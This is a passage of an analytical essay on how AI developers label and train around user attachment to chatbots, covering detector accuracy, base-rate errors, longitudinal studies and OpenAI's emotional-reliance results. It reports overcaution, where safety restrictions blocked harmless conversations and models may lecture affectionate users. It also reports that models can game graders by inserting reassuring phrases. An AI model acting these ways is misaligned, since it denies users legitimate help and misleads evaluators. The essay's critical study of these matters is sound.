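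The researchers then asked three openly available language models to find each behaviour. The models judged one message at a time, with up to five messages on either side for context. Their scores combine precision (the share of flagged messages that really show the behaviour) and recall (the share of real cases they find):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A satisfactory detector needed an F1 of at least 0.70, the score it would get if, for example, 70% of its flags were correct and it found 70% of the real cases. It also had to meet a second threshold for performance on both kinds of message. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and prompt met both thresholds. The F1 for treating the AI as a genuine companion only just reached 0.70. No detector found any cases of the two behaviours closest to displacement and loss of control.

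The high scores may overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. One detector scored a perfect 1.00 for users who felt less alone, but this behaviour occurred only seven times, in four conversations. The researchers also chose the best combination for each behaviour using the same messages they scored it on, which tends to inflate the scores. And one in five test messages showed the behaviour being detected, far more than in most real chats, so precision would be lower in use. A developer who adopted these detectors would identify many people who confide in a chatbot but might miss people who can't stop using one.

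### Three explanations for the same correlation

Surveys can reach many more people and cover life outside the chat. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) reviewed research on engagement with conversational AI and dependence on it. People who were more engaged or scored higher on dependence tended to be lonelier and more socially anxious, and to report more symptoms of depression. But most of these studies surveyed people only once.

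The AI may have made some of these people lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with others. But lonely people may also be more likely to look for an AI friend, or something else may cause both the loneliness and the AI use. For example, a student who moves abroad may have nobody to eat with and start chatting to an AI in her own language. The move made her lonely and gave her a reason to chat, so deleting the app would not remove the cause of her loneliness.

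These explanations can all be true, even of one person at different times, but they call for different responses. If attachment causes loneliness, an assistant might help by discouraging attachment. If loneliness leads people to become attached, the label may still identify people who need company, but weakening the attachment could take away one of their few comforts.

Survey findings conflict on whether people with few human contacts fare better or worse with AI company. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a study from Guangzhou, China, found that people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who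 didn't, and that the difference was larger among people with weaker human connections.

The Guangzhou researchers also measured emotional dependence and found the opposite. Among people who used AI for company, the more dependent ones were lonelier, even after the researchers adjusted for frequency of use and human support. This is some evidence for separating dependence from affection and habit. But the researchers measured everything at one time and note that their measure of dependence needs further validation. Lonely people may also find it harder to do without the AI because they have fewer alternatives.

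### Following the same people for months

If researchers survey the same people repeatedly, they can see whether chatbot use or loneliness changes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

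The effect may run in both directions, and each could reinforce the other. But if chatbot use seriously damages people's social lives, we would expect to see it in the broader measure too. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed. Leaving out background factors such as age, their model of well-being was:

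later well-being = a × earlier well-being + b × later engagement + c × earlier engagement

The number c measures the direct link between how someone used chatbots at the start and their well-being a year later. For all three kinds of engagement, it was close to zero (between −0.03 and −0.04) and not statistically significant. There was also an indirect link, because people who were heavily engaged at the start tended to remain so, and those heavily engaged at the end had lower well-being. For intensity of use, this added another −0.03. Together, the two links mean that a user one standard deviation above average in intensity would have well-being about 0.06 standard deviations lower a year later, which is far too small a difference to predict an individual's well-being.

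The indirect link also depends on two things that participants reported in the same survey. A man who had just lost his job might feel miserable and talk to his chatbot more that month, and the model would give the same result. The same problem applies to time spent with other people in person, which the researchers measured only at the end. More engaged users spent less time with others (−0.14 to −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The chatbot may have displaced their friends, or they may have used it more because their friends were busy.

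Neither of these studies measured an attachment bond. Zhang's team came closest by measuring companionship use, but someone can use a chatbot for company without caring which one it is. The most intensive users were less likely to return for the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, though such corrections can't recover what the missing people would have answered.

In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked 114 American adults why they used AI and measured problematic use a year later. People who had wanted company or escape scored higher, but so did those who had wanted entertainment or practical help. These motives were linked to later problematic use mainly through what people used AI for, such as managing their feelings, and much less through how often they used it. Problematic use was almost uncorrelated with loneliness at the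 start (0.03) but correlated with loneliness at the end (0.29). This gives little support to the idea that lonely people are more likely to develop problematic use, but the sample was small and only seven people scored above the middle of the scale.

The predictor and the outcome overlap here too. One of the two questions about emotional use is whether people use AI to manage their feelings, and the scale for problematic use covers turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. The two measures would therefore correlate somewhat even if nobody had a problem. Suh and colleagues also dropped the item about trying and failing to cut down, because it resembled another question in their survey, so their outcome lacks one of the clearest signs of impaired control. They measured problematic use only at the end, so we can't tell whether it had increased.

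Following people over time doesn't rule out a third factor. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times over a short period. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness. Shy students may seek more support from chatbots and be more anxious throughout. The researchers tried a model that separates lasting differences between students from changes within each student, but the software could not reach a stable solution.

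### What experiments have changed

Random assignment controls for third factors, but only for the variables researchers assign. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

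In a month-long trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier than others who had started at the same level (a regression coefficient of 0.03). They also socialised less (−0.05) and scored higher on emotional dependence (0.10) and problematic use (0.04). But participants largely chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Someone whose partner left in the second week might well become lonelier and talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT contributed to the small average drop in loneliness over the month.

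The assigned topics are more informative. People assigned to discuss personal matters ended the month slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (0.03), but less emotionally dependent (−0.06). These differences faded among people who talked for longer each day. Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, which participants chose after the assignment, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Even so, the result weakens the case for treating personal disclosure as a warning sign. Disclosure was also the most frequent behaviour in the donated conversations.

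The trial examined attachment only in exploratory analyses. Participants who saw ChatGPT more as a friend socialised less and were more dependent on it by the end, but those who thought it recognised and cared about their troubles socialised more. The researchers measured these perceptions at the end of the trial and present the findings as ideas for later experiments to test.

In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were uncommon, and a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of them. Very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. This helps developers identify which users to look at more closely, but signs of dependence are not a measure of harm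 separate from attachment.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* comes closer to manipulating attachment. The researchers adjusted a language model to be more or less eager for a relationship and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions, which they talked to briefly every weekday for a month. The more eager versions increased attachment, and random assignment lets us attribute the increase to them. They were also more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but this advantage had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Over the month, participants felt sadder at the end of conversations and less understood.

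The researchers interpret this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern known from addiction. That may be right, but most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people often feel sad when something they enjoy is about to end. The researchers found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health after four weeks, but this is not evidence of harm.

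Suh and colleagues followed up participants from an experiment that Chandra and colleagues ran in 2024. For five weeks, 89 people talked to an AI every day about emotional and social matters, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the AI, but neither group reported more dependence. A year later, 114 people came back, 69 from the first group and 45 from the second. The groups did not differ reliably in loneliness, social connectedness or problematic use. The first group was somewhat lonelier, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It is still the most direct test of the three experiments, because the researchers could compare people's lives long after some of them had become more attached.

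Habits can also form without attachment. De Freitas describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. When Zhao and colleagues asked ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks, the slight drop in loneliness came in a group that mostly used it to get work done.

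### Comfort and rare disasters

Some studies have found benefits, mostly over short periods. According to *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety* also suggests an improvement among users of the Korean chatbot Luda Lee, but the study had no comparison group, and people who join such a study at a bad time often feel better a few weeks later anyway.

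The same relationship can both help and hurt. One woman in the donated conversations told her AI partner that it had helped keep her alive, and it encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. She also felt guilty for not spending enough time with it and feared that it no longer cared whether she came back. The coders recorded her distress as a harm. They would probably have recorded a benefit too, but they had no corresponding list of benefits.

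Of the 22 empirical studies in Yan's review, ten mainly reported risks, six reported both risks and benefits, and six were mixed or favourable. None supported a firm causal model. Yan selected and coded the studies alone and did not keep complete search records, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

Average results can hide rare but severe harms. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, reports on a review that links emotional relationships with chatbots to outcomes as serious as self-harm. It also lists "addiction-like attachment" among the bad outcomes, which again counts the supposed cause as one of its effects. A survey of a few hundred people could easily miss a harm that affects one user in ten thousand, and even a very large survey might not reach the people who are worst affected.

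Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are looking for early warning signs in court documents about alleged chatbot harms (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). These records can show how a relationship changed from week to week in more detail than any survey, but they cover only cases that ended in alleged harm. If nine out of ten of these users had told the chatbot they loved it, we would still need to know how many other users write the same thing and are fine. To find out, researchers would have to label a broad sample of users, wait a year, and have someone who hasn't seen the labels ask all of them about their sleep, work and friends.

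## What a conversation can and cannot show about a user

A developer can't interview every user, so a classifier has to work from what people type. People mostly type what they need to get an answer, and much of the evidence for an unhealthy attachment, such as how they have been sleeping, is outside the conversation. The table shows what a conversation may contain about the four requirements for an unhealthy attachment, and about impaired control.

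| What a clinician would ask | What a conversation may contain | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Would another assistant do just as well? | Affectionate words | What the person does when they have a choice |
| Have work or relationships suffered? | A complaint about a boss or a friend | The friend's account, and anything the user hasn't noticed |
| How long has this gone on? | The date, or a word such as "lately" | What the person was like a year ago |
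| Have they tried to stop and failed? | A promise to take a break | Deleted apps, and use of rival products |
| Could something else explain it? | A mention of an illness or a death | A medical history |

What a user writes can be strong evidence. If Owen tells a chatbot character that he has failed two courses because he role-plays until four in the morning, he may be telling the chatbot before he has told any person. But if he never mentions his courses, the labeller can't conclude that they are going well. Omissions aren't random either, since a user like Desmond, who dropped his friends for an AI companion, won't complain about losing them.

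Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't infer users' psychological states from conversations. They expect researchers will need usage records and users' own reports to study compulsive use and the displacement of human relationships. Their coders agreed less about compulsive return than about any other behaviour or harm for which the team could calculate agreement (alpha of 0.53).

### Words that can mislead a labeller

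A user who writes "I would die if you left me" may be playing a character. Sharma and colleagues tell Claude not to count role-play or fiction as reliance, and Nguyen and colleagues removed purely role-played transcripts by hand. Both precautions are sensible, but it is hard to separate fiction from real attachment. One of the 12 conversations in which Nguyen's coders found harm centres on a fictional break-up with a character called Jennifer. The user's jealousy may belong to the story, or the user may be going over a real loss. A shy man might also have his character confess a loneliness that he would never admit to himself.

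Jokes are similarly hard to interpret. Most labellers will understand that "marry me" is a joke when a user says it after the assistant fixes a spreadsheet formula. "Haha, my best friend is a chatbot" is harder to judge, because people often joke about things that bother them.

Affectionate language also varies between cultures. In parts of England a bus driver may call a passenger "love", and many Arabic-speaking men call their male friends "habibi", which means "my beloved". Someone who addresses an assistant this way may only be being polite. A more reserved person may be strongly attached and show it only by apologising for a few days' absence. We can learn little about such differences from the published checks, because all of Nguyen's donors spoke English and Sharma's team compared Claude with a human labeller only on English conversations.

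Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, interviewed three psychiatrists who had rated AI replies to invented messages about mental health. One wanted to know, among other things, how isolated the user was and whom the user might consult, and added, "we don't know these things about the user."

A company that reports a share of its users is in practice counting accounts, and a labeller may not know how many people use each one. For example, a mother and her teenage son might share an account on the kitchen tablet. She asks for recipes at six in the evening, and he writes about his ex-girlfriend after midnight. A labeller who reads their messages as one person's will attribute both people's hours and concerns to a single user. One person may also have several accounts. If someone divides their evenings between three companion apps, each company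 will count them as a light user.

### What memory across conversations adds

Some of these gaps shrink if the assistant can draw on earlier conversations. In an interview for Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he wanted future models to use memory of past conversations to respond better to people who are struggling. If a user resolved in March to stop chatting after midnight and is still chatting at two in the morning in June, the two conversations together are much better evidence of impaired control than either alone.

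*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 766 people in the US, UK and Canada with their answers to a standard questionnaire about symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms had a larger share of their conversations about loneliness or isolation (2.2%, against 0.8% for everyone else) and a larger share between 11 pm and 5 am (14.2%, against 9.7%). Among people with at least six active months, those with more symptoms returned to personal problems in more of those months, a pattern that a labeller reading one message at a time would miss.

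But a longer record doesn't by itself explain a user's behaviour. Sehgal and colleagues could not tell whether people were up late because of insomnia, anxious thoughts, loneliness, shift work or a relative who needed care. It is also unclear what it means when a user stops mentioning something. If Ingrid stops mentioning her sister, they may have quarrelled, or the sister may have moved in, so that Ingrid has less news to pass on. An assistant's memory can also preserve mistakes. If it stores the note "user is lonely" after one bad week, it may interpret a cheerful message in the light of that note months later.

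### How well people and models judge mental states from text

Sehgal and colleagues also tried to use the language of the histories to predict who had moderate symptoms. Their best program would give a randomly chosen person with such symptoms a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person without them 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At its usual setting, the program found just under half of the people with symptoms, and 34% of those it flagged had them. Flagging participants at random would have been right about 25% of the time. The researchers consider this too weak for screening. The program used categories of words, such as pronouns and expressions of anxiety, so a language model that interprets whole conversations might do better.

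Models that read for meaning have had mixed results. Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, gave five language models the transcripts of 555 interviews about stressful experiences. Clinicians had separately diagnosed the same people in structured interviews. The models were right between 49% and 86% of the time, depending on the model and the disorder. The top figure was for depression, which 14.6% of the participants had, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 85.4% of the time. For anxiety disorders, the best model was right 72% of the time, slightly less often than such a program.

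Meehl and Rosen (1955) warned psychologists about this problem in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. The base rate is the share of a population that has a condition. Meehl and Rosen argued that an efficient test must produce more correct decisions than people could make from the base rate alone, and complained that researchers almost never reported base rates. A program that always answers "no" helps nobody, so Zhu and colleagues also used a measure on which such a program scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Their models scored between 0.16 and 0.38, which is better than chance but not good. Several were small models that newer ones have surpassed, but even a better model can't read what the participant left out.

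A passing remark can change how a model labels a user. When one of the models missed an anxiety disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder, its written explanation often mentioned the symptoms, but also that the person was coping or had support. Zhu's team caution that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Still, two equally troubled users might receive different labels because only one happened to mention a helpful sister.

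Results also vary with the question. *Why Are We Lonely?* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 60 Reddit posts and found that it matched the reference answers about loneliness 76% of the time for caregivers and 80% for other people. Agreement on individual questions ranged from 62% to 97%.

Professionals also have trouble with written accounts. In *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025), mental health professionals and language models tried to diagnose personality disorders from people's descriptions of their own lives. Several of the best models scored above the professionals' average. Both groups usually missed narcissistic personality disorder, and the professionals often judged that an account contained too little evidence for a diagnosis.

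That judgement can be fairly reliable. For *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists read 1,048 clinical notes and agreed in 90.4% of cases on whether a note contained enough information for a diagnosis. The researchers used these judgements to build a test in which a model may diagnose, ask for clarification or abstain. Clinical notes are much better evidence than chats because they record a professional's observations. Anthropic's four-level attachment scale, from none to severe, has no "I can't tell" option for raters.

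### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector will raise many false alarms if the condition is rare. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of unaffected people it leaves alone. Neither tells us the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who really have the condition:

positive predictive value = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + false flags)

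Suppose a developer has a million users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are unhealthily attached. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 1,350 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. The positive predictive value is 1,350 ÷ 11,335, or about 12%, so about seven out of eight flagged users are not unhealthily attached. With a specificity of 99.9%, the false flags fall to about 1,000 and the positive predictive value rises to about 57%.

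People often confuse these probabilities. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues mistook the chance that a patient shows a sign for the chance that someone with the sign is a patient. Even if nearly every dependent user looks forward to the next conversation, most people who look forward to it may not be dependent. Rosen applied similar reasoning to suicide in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, and pointed out that the same limits affect the prediction of any infrequent event.

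Two teams have tested detectors for mental health crises, which users tend to describe more explicitly than attachment. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter made by their employer, Verily, on 1,800 simulated messages. Half the messages described crises, and almost all of the filter's flags were correct. The team calculated that if 2% of messages described a crisis, only 71.6% of flags would be correct. On a second set of messages, the filter's specificity (the share of non-crisis messages it correctly left unflagged) fell from 99.2% to 85.9%.

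*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector of suicide risk and self-harm on real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs most of the team. Clinicians who hadn't seen the detector's results read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicide risk or self-harm in six. The detector had flagged all six and five others, so six of its 11 flags (54.5%) were correct. With only six real cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. The table shows what would happen if each detector performed as well on a condition that affects 0.15% of users.

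| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that would be correct at 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 90% | 99% | 12% |
| Illustration with fewer false alarms | 90% | 99.9% | 57% |
| Nelson and colleagues, simulated messages | 99.0% | 99.2% | 16% |
| Stamatis and colleagues, real conversations | 100% | 99.16% | 15% |

A low positive predictive value may be acceptable if a flag only sends a conversation to someone who can check it. In one batch of 10,000 conversations, clinicians reviewed 276 that the Ash detector had flagged at its most cautious setting but a separate safety classifier had not. They found no suicide risk or self-harm in 231. The detector worked as its makers intended, because the clinicians corrected its mistakes before anyone acted on them.

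Real users' messages can also be harder to understand than test messages. One Ash user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how close the user was to acting on them. Once the user wrote only in this code, the safety classifier no longer flagged the messages.

False alarms accumulate when a developer classifies each message separately. A detector that wrongly flags one ordinary message in 10,000 has a specificity of 99.99%. But someone who sends 100 ordinary messages a week has about a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once that week, if the errors are independent. If one flag is enough to label a user, the detector's specificity for users is only 99%, as in the first row of the table.

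### When the base rate comes from a detector

The illustration treated 0.15% as the true rate, but that figure is OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment and comes from the company's own detection system. If OpenAI simply counted the users whom its system flagged, the result would depend on the system's errors:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If nobody had the condition, the first part would be zero, and a detector with a specificity of 99.85% would still wrongly flag 0.15% of users, the same rate the company reported. That is an extreme case, and some ChatGPT users surely are strongly attached. With 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, a reported rate of 0.15% would correspond to a true rate of about 0.056%. Platformer multiplied 0.15% by 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people with a potentially unhealthy bond. With the sensitivity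 and specificity assumed here, the number would be about 445,000.

Missed cases can also make the estimate too low. A detector that raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases would report 0.15% when the true rate was 0.30%. OpenAI may have corrected its estimate for both kinds of error, but it has not published the calculation. It acknowledges the general problem in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

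### Why a high test score may not carry over

Developers usually test a detector on a set with far more positive examples than real traffic contains, because otherwise they would need an enormous number of messages to find enough of them. Nguyen and colleagues warn readers not to take the precision from their own test, in which one message in five was positive, as an estimate for ordinary use. (Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and recall is another name for sensitivity.)

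If a detector has a precision and recall of 0.9 on a test set of 500 messages, 100 of which show heightened attachment, it finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 10 of the other 400, a false positive rate of 2.5%. If the developer then ran it on a million real messages, 300 of which (0.03%) showed heightened attachment, the same error rates would produce 270 correct flags and about 25,000 wrong ones. Its precision would fall from 90% to about 1%. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 3,700 ordinary messages.

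This too is only an illustration, and it may be too pessimistic about detectors like Nguyen's. Half of the negative messages in that test showed some other form of reliance, so they were probably harder to classify than a request for a recipe. But 400 negative messages are too few to settle the question, because a detector that made no mistakes on them could still have a false positive rate as high as about 0.75%. To find out how the detector will perform, a developer needs to run it on a large random sample of real messages and have people check the flags.

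### What agreement between clinicians measures

The 71–77% agreement that OpenAI reported among clinicians was about the model's replies. Two psychiatrists might agree that a reply to a lonely-sounding user is kind and sensibly mentions other people, without judging whether the user is lonely.

The percentage also includes agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

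A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Calculating it requires knowing how often the clinicians chose each answer, which OpenAI has not published. If every clinician rated half of the replies desirable, chance agreement would be 50%, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they all favoured the same answer and gave it to 80% of the replies, chance agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. The same agreement percentages could therefore reflect moderate agreement or hardly any beyond chance.

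Jafari and colleagues found poor agreement on a similar task. After a 90-minute training session, their three psychiatrists each rated 360 replies on eight scales. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement, and was lowest for whether the AI made its limits clear. One psychiatrist scored 92% of the replies two out of five on that scale because they didn't remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Three people can't represent a profession, but these two understood the scale and disagreed about what an AI should tell its users, so averaging their scores would not make the result more correct.

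Models can be trained or prompted to agree with clinicians when rating an assistant's replies. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models rated replies to users who showed signs of psychosis, and their kappas with the human consensus were between 0.56 and 0.75. Such agreement is useful for grading an assistant, but it does not show whether the models or the humans could tell which users were ill.

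Even perfect agreement between labellers would not show that their labels match the user's actual state. Two clinicians labelled simulated messages for Nelson and colleagues and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99. Their task was fairly easy, since most of the crisis messages were explicit and the rest of the messages were about things like insurance and appointments. But language models had written all 1,800 messages, so no real person was in crisis in any of them.

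## What training on attachment labels teaches a model

An assistant trained on attachment labels will repeat the labels' mistakes in how it treats people. In OpenAI's published example, a user likes talking to AIs more than to real people, and the preferred reply steers them towards human company.

The user's sentence shows only that they say they prefer these conversations. A man with a stutter might write it because his colleagues finish his sentences for him, and he may be avoiding people in a way that makes his life worse. A railway enthusiast might write it because his family is tired of hearing about signal boxes, and he probably just wants to talk about them.

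The preferred reply ends with a question about what makes talking to ChatGPT easier, which is a good question for both men. But the question comes after a statement that they deserve connection with others, and a friend would probably have asked whether they lack it before saying that.

### The rule behind the example

A model trained on thousands of similar pairs will learn some general rule, but several different rules would produce the same preferred replies. The model could learn to bring up other people whenever the user:

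- describes neglecting friends or duties because of the AI;
- compares the AI favourably with people;
- is affectionate towards the AI;
- discusses anything personal.

OpenAI presumably wants something close to the first rule, since its definition refers to attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. But if most of the affectionate users in the training data also neglect their friends, all four rules will earn about the same reward. The model may then learn one that depends on easily recognised words.

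Developers can prevent this by training on conversations in which the user is affectionate and doing well, and rewarding replies that don't bring up the user's friends. OpenAI's announcement contains no such example.

### What OpenAI's results measure

The training clearly changed the model. On OpenAI's automated test, the compliance score for emotional reliance rose from 50.7% to 97.6%, and clinicians' ratings and estimates from real traffic also improved. Mental health, which also had a new test, showed a comparable rise. No other category of disallowed content improved by more than 13 percentage points, so the large gains probably came from targeted training.

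These measures show that replies conform better to OpenAI's standards, but they don't show whether the people who received them slept better or saw more of their friends. OpenAI already tests new models in online experiments, so it could ask participants who agree to a follow-up about their sleep and friendships a few months later.

The 97.6% result on the automated test is also less impressive than it looks. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to get a low score. Every conversation in the test indicates emotional reliance, so a model could do very well by telling every user to call a friend, even if it would give the same reply to someone asking for a recipe.

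### Results from 2026

In its July 2026 tests with simulated users, OpenAI reported that 85.7% of GPT-5.1's replies complied with the emotional reliance policy. Compliance rose to 95.3% for GPT-5.2 and 98.5% for GPT-5.4, fell to 91.5% for GPT-5.5, then rose to 95.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These percentages are based on single replies, so a long conversation may well contain a violation even when the score is high. If 3.9% of replies broke the policy, as in the August test of an updated Sol, and violations were independent, a 20-reply conversation would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one. At the 1.1% rate of the model that Sol replaced, the chance would be about 20%. The true figures are probably lower because violations tend to cluster in the same conversations. The simulated users also try to provoke violations, and OpenAI saw no increase in undesired replies about emotional reliance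 when it tried the August model on real users.

A model's score also depends on the choice of test conversations. In July, the voice model GPT-Live-1 scored lower than its predecessor on one test of emotional reliance, but OpenAI found that it scored higher on another, which used synthetic prompts (0.91 against 0.72). OpenAI says it designed the two tests to cover different risks. Either result alone would be misleading about whether the model had improved.

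The August scores on emotional reliance for teenagers did not differ significantly from those of earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. It also sets a rule, for users of all ages, that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships. A grader can check much of this from the assistant's reply alone, for example by looking for a suggestion that the user doesn't need anyone else.

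### Reacting to words instead of harm

No published test shows whether ChatGPT responds to affectionate words or to signs of harm. There is better evidence that wording can mislead the language models that grade replies. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites a study in which superficial features of replies, especially apologetic language, changed language models' judgements of safety by up to 98%. If a grader gives higher scores to replies with sentences such as "I'm here to add to the people in your life", a model can learn to insert them and change nothing else.

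A model might also learn to treat confiding in it as a symptom. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues examined that showed moderate or severe attachment to Claude, users most often treated it as a substitute therapist. Attachment and talk about personal problems will therefore often occur together in training data from real conversations. A model that confuses them could become guarded with a woman who wants to talk about her miscarriage and has no particular feelings about the assistant. Its caution would also be misplaced, since people assigned to discuss personal matters in the trial by Fang and colleagues became slightly less dependent.

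Developers test for some kinds of over-reaction. OpenAI checks whether its models refuse legitimate requests on sensitive topics, and reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse them or add "unnecessarily judgmental caveats". This is encouraging, but the published result covers sensitive topics in general, so a model could pass such a test and still respond to every compliment with a reminder that it is not a person.

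To measure how often a new model brings up friends or dependence when nothing in the conversation calls for it, OpenAI could adapt a test it ran before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. It took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had that model rewrite the final reply in each, and counted how many of the new replies contained disallowed content.

### What users complained about

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that restrictions meant to protect vulnerable users had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems" (quoted in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). OpenAI had also started moving sensitive conversations to models it considered safer. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, quotes a user who complained that safety updates were "blocking conversations I've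 had safely for months". Another felt lectured and found that ChatGPT had used a different model from the one they had chosen.

These accounts are evidence that safety measures sometimes disrupted conversations users considered harmless. We can't tell how often this happened. The restrictions also covered psychosis, suicide and self-harm, so we also can't tell whether an attachment label was responsible in any particular case. The user whose conversations were blocked may have been wrong about how safe those conversations were.

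People often mention the complaints about losing GPT-4o together with attachment training, but the complaints are weaker evidence about that training because OpenAI removed the model for most users in August 2025, about two months before it released the update on emotional reliance. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) counted only 381 accounts behind the posts in the campaign to bring it back. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, with some people expressing both.

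Many were also angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." People who post under a protest hashtag don't represent all users, but their complaint matters for training because a developer who treats all such anger as a sign of dependence will misunderstand some of it. For example, a designer who has spent months learning to get good ideas from one model has a practical reason to object when it disappears.

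Keeman and Keeman tested the common complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. A clinical psychologist designed 14 emotional conversations, each with ten scripted user messages. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini each replied to every conversation's messages five times, and a language model graded all 2,100 replies out of ten. Average empathy scores were almost the same for all three, between 8.73 and 8.83. Crisis detection rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, but advice safety, which includes leaving some matters to professionals, fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

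The gain in crisis detection could matter a great deal. In a scenario about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored 3.6 on crisis detection when the user first described the problem, whereas GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. The model whose manner some users miss may have been worse at detecting danger.

The empathy result doesn't show that users imagined the change. The researchers told all three models to be warm, and GPT-5-mini is the smallest model of its generation. The grader assessed only how well replies recognised and validated feelings. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, users also complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o. The scripted ten-message conversations couldn't test for this because they had no such shared history.

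### Errors that the scores can hide

The same study illustrates how much a score depends on the grader's instructions. Keeman and Keeman's grader gave GPT-4o 9.91 out of ten for keeping appropriate boundaries between a person and an AI, the highest score of the three models. Clinicians working with OpenAI found considerably more undesired answers from GPT-4o than from the updated GPT-5 in conversations about emotional reliance. The two evaluations used different conversations and standards, so both results may be correct, but a developer who relied on only one would form a very different opinion of GPT-4o depending on which they chose.

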